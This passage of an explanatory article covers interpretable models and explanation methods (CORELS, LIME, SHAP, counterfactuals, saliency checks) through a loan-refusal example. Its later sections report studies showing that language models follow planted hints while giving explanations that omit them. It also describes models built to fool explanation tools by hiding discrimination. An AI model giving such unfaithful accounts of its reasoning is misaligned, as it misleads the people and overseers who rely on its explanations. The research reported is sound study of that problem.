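where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the user sets for each extra rule. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a list of two rules gets 120 of 1,000 old loans wrong. Its value is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. A third rule that reduces the errors to 115 makes the value worse (0.145), while one that reduces them to 105 improves it (0.135). In other words, a rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place.

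There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS rules out whole groups at once. If the best list so far has a value of 0.14 and another list's first rule already gets 150 cases wrong, CORELS can drop every list that starts with that rule, because the first rule that fits a case decides it and later rules can't correct the errors. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower value on the training data. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of model or how well the list will predict new cases.

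To measure that, Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The ten resulting lists were all similar to the one above. They were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The team also tried eight other learning methods, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. None was significantly more accurate.

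Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with ordinary people. They showed 400 online volunteers 50 short descriptions each, from a pool of 1,000 Broward County defendants, and asked who would reoffend within two years. They also trained simple linear models, or weighted sums of the facts. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* and IEEE Spectrum's *Court software no better than Mechanical Turk at predicting repeat crime* report the main figures, which appear here with those for CORELS:

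| Who or what predicts | Facts used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | up to 137 | 65–66% |
| CORELS rule list | age, sex, prior offences | 66.5% |
| Weighted sum of seven facts | those shown to the volunteers | 66.6% |
| Weighted sum of two facts | age, number of prior convictions | about the same as COMPAS |
| One volunteer, on average | seven | 62% |
| Volunteers' answers combined | seven | 67% |

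The samples differ slightly, so a gap of one point means little. The company that sells COMPAS called the study "highly misleading".

None of these predictors is very good. About 48% of the defendants in the pool were arrested again, so a program that always predicted "no" would have been right 52% of the time. The secret formula, with 137 inputs, did no better than predictions based on two or three facts that a court clerk could look up, but small models might not match a better opaque model on richer data.

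The comparison with people has held up less well. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got much the same result (64% for people and 65% for COMPAS). But the volunteers had learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do. For violent crime, where only 11% were arrested again, volunteers without this feedback were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%. (Always predicting "no" would also score 89%.)

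Lin and colleagues also trained their own weighted sums, which did at least as well as the commercial tools. In one set of records, they gave volunteers and models ten extra facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The half whom volunteers ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, barely better than chance. The figure was 74% for a commercial tool and 80% for the researchers' weighted sum. So two facts are not always enough, but a model that uses more can still be fairly simple.

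### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin explains these ties with what she calls a Rashomon set, which contains every model that predicts almost as well as the best one. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Because any dataset is limited, many quite different models may fit it about equally well. If these models are numerous and varied enough, some are probably simple.

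The old loans that fitted several sets of parameters equally well are a small example of this. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes a real one, in which researchers used 7,214 records to generate 350 nearly optimal models of reoffending, each a weighted sum of the same six facts.

Rudin presents this as a theory, and it does not guarantee a simple model for any particular task. It also means that an applicant's result can depend on which of several equally accurate models the bank picked, as with the old loans. Rudin regards the choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. With a readable model, the applicant can at least see what the bank chose, but the bank should still tell her why it chose that model.

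### What readability costs

Rudin argues that a more accurate model doesn't have to be harder to read when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as the entries on a form, although many engineers assume it does. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable additive model, which predicted as well as the opaque ones and won a prize.

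Being able to read a model can also help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed by at most 1%. The team improved its predictions much more by reading the models to find mistakes in the data and correcting those mistakes.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* (2023) describes a broader comparison covering nearly 100 datasets. For almost 70% of them, researchers could use a readable model without losing accuracy. For the other 30% or so, using a readable model meant losing some accuracy. Methods of both kinds have changed since, so a bank should compare current ones on its own records.

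Comparing readable and opaque models also requires choosing the right measure. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained seven kinds of model on two public problems: finding pupils at risk of failing, and finding houses worth at least $645,000 so that tax assessors could inspect them. The best opaque and best readable models differed by about one percentage point in overall accuracy on each problem. But the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Among the houses that the models ranked highest, 85% of the best opaque model's choices were correct, compared with 78% of the best readable model's, a difference of 70 useful visits in every 1,000. For the pupils, both models scored 77% on this measure.

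Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain serious decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal is to require organisations to report how accurate a readable model would be. This is easier to enforce, but a company that sells opaque models has little reason to train a good readable rival, so someone else should train it.

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the readable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property, and gave each person one readable and one opaque model. Participants had to predict a model's output for a particular pupil or house, and name the factor that most affected the model's outputs overall. They did no better with the readable models, and found them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree named the factor in its first question, even when another factor had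 a larger effect.

This is a useful warning to anyone who plans to give applicants a diagram. But the participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and for every model, including the opaque ones, they saw a summary of which factors mattered most. The researchers admit that the wording of the second task confused some people. The study tested whether people could tell what a model would do. An auditor who has a week to check why the bank refused someone can do it if the model is a decision tree, but may not be able to if it is a random forest.

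### Carrying readability into neural networks

None of these small models can match a neural network's accuracy when the input is a photograph, a recording or a long text. A rule about one pixel is useless for recognizing a bird, for example, because the bird can appear anywhere in the picture. Some researchers therefore keep the neural network but restrict how it can reach its answer.

Rudin and her colleagues built a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of the pictures it was trained on. To identify a sparrow, it matches the head to a stored sparrow's head and the throat to a stored throat, then adds up the similarities. The answer comes from these comparisons, so a user who sees them sees the steps that produced it rather than an explanation constructed afterwards. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on, but harder to train. The user still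 can't see whether it counts two heads as similar because of their shape, their colour, the lighting or something else.

Concept-based models use concepts that people have named instead of picture parts. One network scores the input on each concept, and a small readable model makes the decision from those scores alone. Suppose the bank wants to consider letters from applicants. The network could score each letter for "illness caused the default" and "the debt is now repaid", and a score card could add points for each. If the network scores a letter wrongly, the loan officer can correct that score and see whether the decision changes.

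This approach has several drawbacks. Someone has to choose the concepts and usually label many examples of each. If the list leaves out something important, the model may become less accurate. It may also encode the missing information in the scores for the listed concepts. For instance, "illness" scores of 0.81 and 0.84 could indicate different things about the applicant's job, although a reader would take both to mean "probably yes". The step from the letter to the scores also remains as opaque as before.

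OpenAI has tried to make the whole network simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code and set all but the largest parameters to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it alone, which they call a circuit. To find it, they fixed the other units at their average values, so those units carried no information about the case. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

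The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. Because they used the circuit to predict a mistake they had not seen, this is strong evidence that they had understood it.

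The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think the models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The team picked three circuits that looked simple, and studying each one by hand took about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining parameters can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models. But a bank cannot buy one of these models today to read its contracts.

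### How readable models go wrong

A model of a readable type can still be too big to read. Rudin notes that older methods for building trees and rule lists might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate, because they add conditions one at a time without searching for the best combination. She cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

The names used in a readable model can also be misleading. The models of "recidivism" described above mostly predict arrests, and a person can reoffend without being arrested or be arrested without having reoffended. Farid told IEEE Spectrum that black people in America are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. A rule about "prior offences" can reproduce that disparity. The CORELS list does not use race, yet Angelino and colleagues found that, like COMPAS, it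 wrongly predicted an arrest far more often for black people than for white people. Because the list is simple, it was easy to find a likely reason, which is that the black defendants in the records were younger on average and had longer criminal histories. Finding that reason did not settle whether it is fair to use age and criminal history.

At first, the most important factors in the housing problem were always postcodes. Bell and colleagues removed them, partly because postcodes can stand in for race.

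A readable model also gives the wrong answer if someone enters the wrong facts. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 9% of forms with nine entries. Angelino and colleagues mention a public risk score that officials miscalculated in serious criminal cases even though it had only nine factors. The miscalculations led to a lawsuit.

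A score card can't detect another customer's default on the applicant's file either, but it does show her which entry to dispute.

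## Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

A bank can run an opaque network as often as it likes, on real or made-up applications. Several methods use such runs to explain the network's decisions afterwards. They don't look inside the network, so they work on any model. Rudin would prefer that the bank use a readable model, but many lenders already rely on two of these methods, LIME and SHAP, to choose the reasons they send to people they refuse (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, 2024).

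Anyone can work out exactly what the toy model does without these methods, so it is a good example for showing what each one produces.

### Fitting a simple model around one decision

A winding road is almost straight over a few metres, and a complicated model may likewise follow a simple pattern close to any one case. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, looks for that pattern. For the refused applicant it would work like this:

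1. List the facts on her form that can be switched off: steady income, long-standing address, past default.
2. Make variants of the form by switching some of them to "no".
3. Run the bank's model on each variant and record the score.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more the variant resembles her real form.
5. Find the weighted sum of the facts that best reproduces the scores, and limit how many facts it may use so that a person can read it.

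In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the bank's model, z is a variant, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real form and σ is a width that the user sets.

There are only eight variants here, so the bank can use them all. With a very large width, every variant counts equally, and the best fit starts at 25 and gives income +40, address +20 and the default −40. The total is 45 rather than her real score of 50, because a plain sum can't include a bonus that depends on two facts at once. If the width is narrower, so that each switched fact cuts a variant's weight to a quarter, income gets 46 and address 26. If only her real form and the variants one step away count, income gets 50 and address 30. LIME can therefore give income anything from 40 to 50,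 depending on the width, and the bank can't determine the right width from anything about the applicant.

With more facts, the program has to sample variants at random, so two runs can also give different answers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that LIME's procedure introduces.

Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged other limits. A simple sum may not describe the model well if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, though the program can measure how badly the sum fits and report this to the user. The choice of parts to switch also limits what LIME can explain. For pictures, it greys out patches, so it cannot explain why a model labels a photograph "retro" when the reason is a brown tint across the whole image.

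LIME can still reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME showed that, for one message, the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone could confirm the fault without trusting LIME, by counting words in the training data.

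### Dividing the score among the facts

SHAP gives each input factor an attribution, its share of the credit or blame for the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for assigning these shares from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members according to what each adds.

The rule needs a baseline to compare the applicant with. Suppose the bank uses someone with "no" for all three facts, who scores 30. The applicant scores 50, so there are 20 points to divide. The bank starts from the baseline and adds her facts one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. The order matters because of the 20-point bonus. If income comes before address, income adds 30 points and address adds 30. If address comes first, it adds only 10, and income then adds 50. The default takes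 off 40 points whenever it comes. Three facts can be added in six orders, with income ahead of address in three of them, so the averages are

- income: (3 × 30 + 3 × 50) / 6 = +40
- address: (3 × 30 + 3 × 10) / 6 = +20
- default: −40

These add up to 20, as they should. The general formula for factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of factors and the sum covers every set S of the other factors, including the empty set. The second bracket is what i adds to the score once the facts in S are in place, |S| is the number of facts in S, and the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those facts come before i.

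Lundberg and Lee's case for this rule is that it is the only way of sharing out a score that has three properties:

- *Local accuracy.* The attributions and the baseline score add up to the model's actual output.
- *Missingness.* A fact that is absent from the case gets nothing.
- *Consistency.* If the model changes so that a factor adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

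LIME with its usual weights does not guarantee these properties, and the fit that gave the applicant 45 points violates local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee also found different weights that make a LIME-style fit produce Shapley values. This gave them a practical way to estimate the values, since the exact formula needs every combination of factors, and a model with 50 factors has far too many combinations to run.

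SHAP normally uses the average over many past cases as its baseline. If a quarter of past applicants had a default, defaults lower the average score by 10 points, so this applicant's default gets −30 instead of −40. Someone without a default would get +10 for not having one.

To leave a fact out, the software usually replaces it with values from other applicants, as if the facts on a form were unrelated. The bank's model may then have to score a 19-year-old who has lived at one address for 25 years. The training data included no such person, but the model's score still counts towards the attribution.

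### Finding the smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. They argued that explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time without describing the model's internal logic.

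In the toy model, the applicant scores 0 points if only her steady income is removed, 20 if only her long-standing address is removed and 90 if only the default is removed. Her counterfactual is therefore "no past default", which she cannot act on.

When the facts are amounts, the program has to search. It looks for a changed application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, y′ is the score she needs and d measures how far apart the two applications are. The program raises λ until the score comes close enough to y′.

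The explanation an applicant gets depends on the choice of d, the distance measure. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies between people, then adding up the results. Suppose another applicant could reach the cut-off by earning £6,000 more or by staying three more years at her address. If applicants typically differ from the median by £12,000 in income and four years at an address, the distances are 0.5 and 0.75. The bank tells her to earn more because that is the smaller distance, though she might find it much easier to stay where she is. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

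Their own experiment shows how much can go wrong. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test, then searched for changes to five students' data that would give each an average prediction. The students' real grade averages ran from 2.4 to 3.7. With an ordinary measure of distance, the search suggested impossible averages, including −1.6 and 8.4. With the adjusted measure, it left the grades alone and changed the test scores, but it also changed both black students' race to white.

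That result is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on, so the model may have used an applicant's race even if her counterfactual mentions only her income.

### Why the numbers differ

The methods give these answers about the same refusal:

| Question | Income | Address | Default | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
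| Why did she score 50 when someone with "no" for everything scores 30? (Shapley) | +40 | +20 | −40 | 20 |
| Why did she score 50 when the same person without a default scores 90? (Shapley) | 0 | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| How many points does each fact contribute, if the bank switches off one at a time? | +50 | +30 | −40 | 40 |
| Which plain sum best fits the cases around hers? (LIME) | +40 to +50 | +20 to +30 | −40 | 20 to 40 |
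| What is the smallest change that would get her the loan? (counterfactual) | – | – | remove it | – |

So the bank could truthfully tell her that her income was worth 40 points, 50 points or nothing, because each calculation is correct.

She scores only 20 points above the all-"no" baseline, but switching off one fact at a time gives a total of 40. This method counts the 20-point bonus twice, because she loses it if either her income or her address is switched off. The Shapley rule avoids this by assigning 10 points of the bonus to each fact. That is a reasonable convention, but the split is not part of the model.

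The default gets −40 in every row that has a number because it does not interact with any other factor. In a network where most factors interact, the bank can't expect any factor's number to be this consistent across rows.

These figures also explain her score, but she asked about the decision. The bank can apply the Shapley calculation to the decision by counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Against the all-"no" baseline, income then gets +½ and the default −½. The address gets 0 because it never changes the outcome.

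Anyone explaining the decision should therefore state what they are comparing the applicant with. She wants to know why the bank did not approve her, so it makes sense to compare her with someone it did approve. If the bank picks the all-"no" baseline instead, it can truthfully report that her income mattered as much as her default, but that would not help her.

### Checking that an explanation depends on the model

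With a real network, nobody has a known answer to compare an explanation with. Researchers have to look for signs that it is wrong.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map, or heat map, is an attribution that highlights the pixels in a picture that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind shows each pixel's gradient, which is how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly.

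"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests maps that are meant to show which parts of an input most affected a network's output. Its main check replaces the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and draws the map again. Randomizing the parameters erases what the network learned, so if the map hardly changes, it cannot have been showing what the network learned. A bank could run the same check on the program that explains its loan refusals. If the program still gives a past default as the reason after the bank scrambles the scoring rule, its explanation does not depend on that rule.

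The other check is to train a second network on the same pictures with the labels shuffled, so that it can only memorise them, and then compare the two networks' heat maps. If a heat map for a medical scan looks the same whether the network learned from real diagnoses or shuffled ones, it doesn't explain the diagnosis.

Plain gradients passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, a method that relies on one of the network's later layers. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper and more attractive pictures, failed. Some other methods gave mixed results. Their maps of a bird photograph still showed the bird's outline after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced maps much like those of the methods that failed. A heat map that outlines the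 bird may therefore show only what is in the photograph.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defend the methods that failed. They note that standard test pictures usually contain a single object in the middle. An untrained network may respond to that object too, so its map can look like the trained network's even if the method works. They built pictures that each combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed.

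Yona and Greenfeld still agree that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model. But they worry that, with suitable pictures, both methods they tested pass the check, so it no longer helps anyone choose between them. Passing is weak evidence in any case, because a method that reported every attribution with the wrong sign would also change whenever the parameters changed, and would pass. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes an image classifier with built-in heat maps, applies it to those maps and finds that they change a great deal when the parameters are randomised.

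### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two explanations of the same loan decision, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing the loan and another in which it counted towards approving it.

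The interviewees expected the methods to agree on which factors mattered most, in what order and in which direction. They did not expect the numbers to match, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. Krishna and co-authors measured these kinds of agreement among six methods, using models that predicted reoffending and credit risk or classified news articles and photographs. The methods often disagreed, and the disagreement tended to be worse when there were more input factors. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words.

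For photographs, how closely the methods agreed depended on the size of the image parts they ranked. LIME and SHAP both divided the picture into patches and ranked them very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods ranked single pixels, and their rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. When the explanations disagreed and one came from SHAP, people chose the SHAP explanation about two-thirds of the time.

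Some of this disagreement is harmless, as in the loan table, where the rows correspond to different questions and the user only has to decide which one to ask. But disagreement is a problem when the user doesn't know what the questions are, or when a method estimates its own quantity badly.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, and using explanations alongside other checks. The second idea is sensible. The first could make a model simpler and easier to describe, but it could also remove disagreement as a useful warning, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

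Retraining causes a kind of disagreement that no method can remove. In the old loans, income and address always went together, so training could put most of the points on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when input factors are correlated like this, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. The core of the proof takes four lines, and a computer has verified every step using the language Lean.

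In the loan example, suppose one trained version of the model relies more on income, and another, equally accurate, relies more on address. A faithful ranking of the factors is unstable because it puts income first for one version and address first for the other. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one version. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two factors tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. A bank that retrains its model every month should probably report such factors as a group, or tell applicants that the order may change.

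### Models built to mislead the methods

The example so far has assumed that the bank is honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone can build a model to mislead both methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on made-up cases, which often look unlike real ones. A model can therefore discriminate by race when it judges real people but use harmless factors on the made-up cases, so that the explanations show those factors instead of race.

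*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such models. Such defences are useful, but a regulator should not depend on them, because a dishonest lender can look for ways round them. It is safer to compare how the bank treated real applicants who were equally likely to repay, as researchers did with police stops. The regulator also has to confirm that the model it examines is the one that made the decisions.

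### What an attribution cannot reveal

An applicant who reads "income: +10" will probably conclude that earning more would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this conclusion may be unjustified.

Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. *Complete* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, like Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy. *Linear* means that if the model just adds up a separate curve for each factor, each factor's attribution depends only on its own curve. Unlike LIME and plain gradients, SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

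Suppose the applicant earns £30,000, the baseline is someone who earns £20,000, and the bank could be using either of two models:

- In model A, income is worth 40 points at £20,000 and 50 points at £30,000, and keeps rising.
- In model B, income is worth 40 points at £20,000, climbs to 60 at £26,000, then falls to 50 at £30,000 and keeps falling.

Both models add the other facts separately. Any complete and linear method must give income an attribution of 50 − 40 = +10 under both. But a pay rise would help her under model A and hurt her under model B, and she cannot tell from the attribution which model she faces.

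The theorem extends this to any two ways the model might behave near the applicant. It holds under these conditions:

- The factor can take a range of values around hers, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in either way near her case and to follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size are.
- She has only the attribution to go on, and knows nothing else that narrows down the model.

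Then no test based on the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the worst case, its sensitivity and specificity (the rates at which it gets "yes" cases and "no" cases right) add up to no more than 1. Tossing a coin and ignoring the model gives ½ + ½ = 1.

The theorem does not cover the toy model, whose three facts can only be "yes" or "no", or models that are plain weighted sums, where these methods work. It also concerns the worst case, so the methods could work better on real networks. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They checked whether attributions could reveal which way to change a factor and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradients did much better on some of the tabular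 data, though not reliably, and no method did much better than chance on images.

SHAP divides the difference between a score and a baseline among the model's inputs, and "+10" is a correct share under both models. This can still be useful to an engineer who wants to know why a score is unusually far from the average. SHAP was never meant to predict the effect of changing an input, but people use attributions for that. Bilodeau and co-authors cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the trial's result.

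### Running the model again

Bilodeau and co-authors recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model enough times to answer it. In one of their examples, the question is whether any of ten pixels affects a prediction, as would happen if a network had learned to read a watermark on an X-ray. For a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never report a false one. A bank whose model uses a few dozen facts from a form can often do this with fewer runs.

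Cheon, Friedler and Ustun built a method for lenders on this idea. For each fact about an applicant, the program lists the values she could change it to, given that she can't get younger and that a longer account history also means a higher age. It runs the model on each value and reports the share that would get her the loan, called the responsiveness score. In their example, the applicant is 24 and has three loans and no guarantor. Finding a guarantor would lead to approval, so having a guarantor scores 1. Two of the three possible reductions in the number of loans would also lead to approval, so the number of loans scores ⅔, and age scores 0.

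They compared this with LIME and SHAP on three public lending datasets. On the FICO dataset, with a simple linear model of repayment, 41% of refused applicants could have got the loan by changing a single fact. Another 37% would have had to change two or more, and for 22% no possible change would have worked. Each LIME or SHAP explanation listed the four facts the method ranked highest. In 93% of LIME's explanations and 77% of SHAP's, changing just one of those four facts could not have got the person the loan.

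The applicant with the past default would be among those who can do nothing to get approved. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a lender should alert its developers or the regulator instead of sending such people a list of factors that looks like advice. A letter could still name the default, so that she can dispute it if it is not hers, and add that no change she can make now would alter the decision.

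Running the model can also reveal behaviour that no list of factors would show. On another dataset, one person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, but not at 55%. Another person, who earned 4,100 a month, could have got the loan only by earning at least 581 less, like the applicant under model B. A bank that finds such a case has probably found a fault in its model, and should correct the fault before explaining the decision.

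### Language models

These methods are harder to use when the model reads text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that LIME and similar methods need too much computing power to scale well to language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. As a shortcut, some researchers have looked at a model's attention, the numbers that set how much each word draws on the others. Others dispute that attention explains the output, and Barez and colleagues compare that dispute to the earlier one about heat maps.

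The usual way to test an attribution for text is to delete the words it ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this is unreliable for large language models. A model may still classify a review as positive without any of the words that express an opinion, because it relies on what it learned in training. It may refuse to answer if the deletions leave the text looking strange. The output can also change because a comma is missing, or because the software picks output words partly at random.

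Suppose a bank's language model approves an applicant whose letter mentions an illness, but refuses her when that sentence is deleted. The model may have responded to the illness or to the shorter length of the letter. The bank can test this by running both versions 20 times each, along with a third version that keeps the illness but omits another sentence of the same length. If the model approves the full letter 18 times, the letter without a sentence about the weather 17 times, and the letter without the illness 4 times, the illness very probably made the difference.

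## Asking an AI system for its own reasons

If a bank's language model refuses an applicant, the bank can ask it why. The model will answer in ordinary sentences, as a loan officer would, perhaps citing the past default as the deciding factor. This explanation takes almost no effort to produce, and the applicant can read it without help and ask a follow-up question. But Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong. The bank therefore needs a way to check the stated reasons that does not depend on how persuasive they sound.

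### Planting a hint

Researchers began much as psychologists had, by setting up a decision so that they knew one of its causes. They asked a model a question, asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, and looked for cases where the answer changed. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that models could follow the hint and then justify the answer on other grounds. Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported that these models also didn't always mention the hints they used.

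These tests measure the rate of disclosure, which is the share of changed decisions where the model's explanation mentions what changed them. Suppose the bank runs 200 applications through its model twice, the second time with a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The note turns 40 approvals into refusals, and 12 of the 40 explanations mention it, so the rate of disclosure is 30%. The other 28 explanations may cite debts or a short time at one address, but the model had approved the same applications with those facts in them.

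This test counts only the cases in which the hint worked, so a model that listed every fact in the file as a reason would get a perfect score. It also requires a model that hints can influence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models increasingly ignore hints, which leaves little to measure. If the manager's note had changed only two decisions out of 200, the bank would have learned that its model resists such notes, but almost nothing about its explanations. Anthropic acknowledged in the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that it had no workable test specifically for whether a model's reasoning was faithful.

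### Predicting the next decision

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that needs no trick. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do with a similar case. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. The researchers pick a second case that is nearly the same, usually with no more than two facts changed.
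3. An observer sees the first case, the decision and the second case, and predicts how the model will decide the second.
4. The observer reads the explanation and predicts again.
5. The model decides the second case, and the researchers mark both predictions.

Suppose the model refuses an applicant who has a past default and has just moved house. A second applicant has also just moved but has no default. An observer who reads that the default decided the first case will predict that the model approves the second applicant, while one who reads that the move decided it will predict a refusal. These predictions conflict, so at least one of the explanations would have misled its reader.

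The score, which Mayne and colleagues call normalized simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer predicts 80% of decisions correctly without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, meaning the explanations produced 30% of the possible improvement. A score of 1 means the observer predicted every decision correctly with the explanations, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means the observer would have done better without them. The gain is divided by the possible improvement because an observer who is already right 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points, while one who is right 60% of the time can gain 40.

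Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. For six of the datasets, the models predicted heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned more than $50,000, and whether a bank's customer would open a savings product. The seventh consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models, four of them from the 18, served as the observers.

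Both cases in a pair came from the original data, except in the dilemmas, which the researchers generated. Earlier tests had often created the second case by editing the first, which can produce nonsense. In one example, changing a single fact turned a junior employee into an executive with a junior's salary. A model's response to an impossible person may reveal little about how it treats real people.

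Every model's explanations helped the observers on average, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. For example, GPT-5.2's explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a score of 0.35. The smallest Qwen model scored lowest. Bigger models did better within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

This is good evidence that self-explanations carry information, though the scores probably overstate their value slightly. Without an explanation, the observers tended to expect the model to change its answer when it did not. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model kept its answer, depending on the observer, and reading the explanation cut that rate by a third to a half. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning that the model had firm grounds for its answer, whatever they were. The two best observers also gained less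 than the other three, roughly a quarter of the possible improvement compared with a third.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not always score 1, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect for two models by running them many times. For one of the Qwen models, an observer who always picked the model's most likely answer would have scored 0.78. The actual score was 0.36, so this variation explains only part of the shortfall.

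### Explanations that mislead every observer

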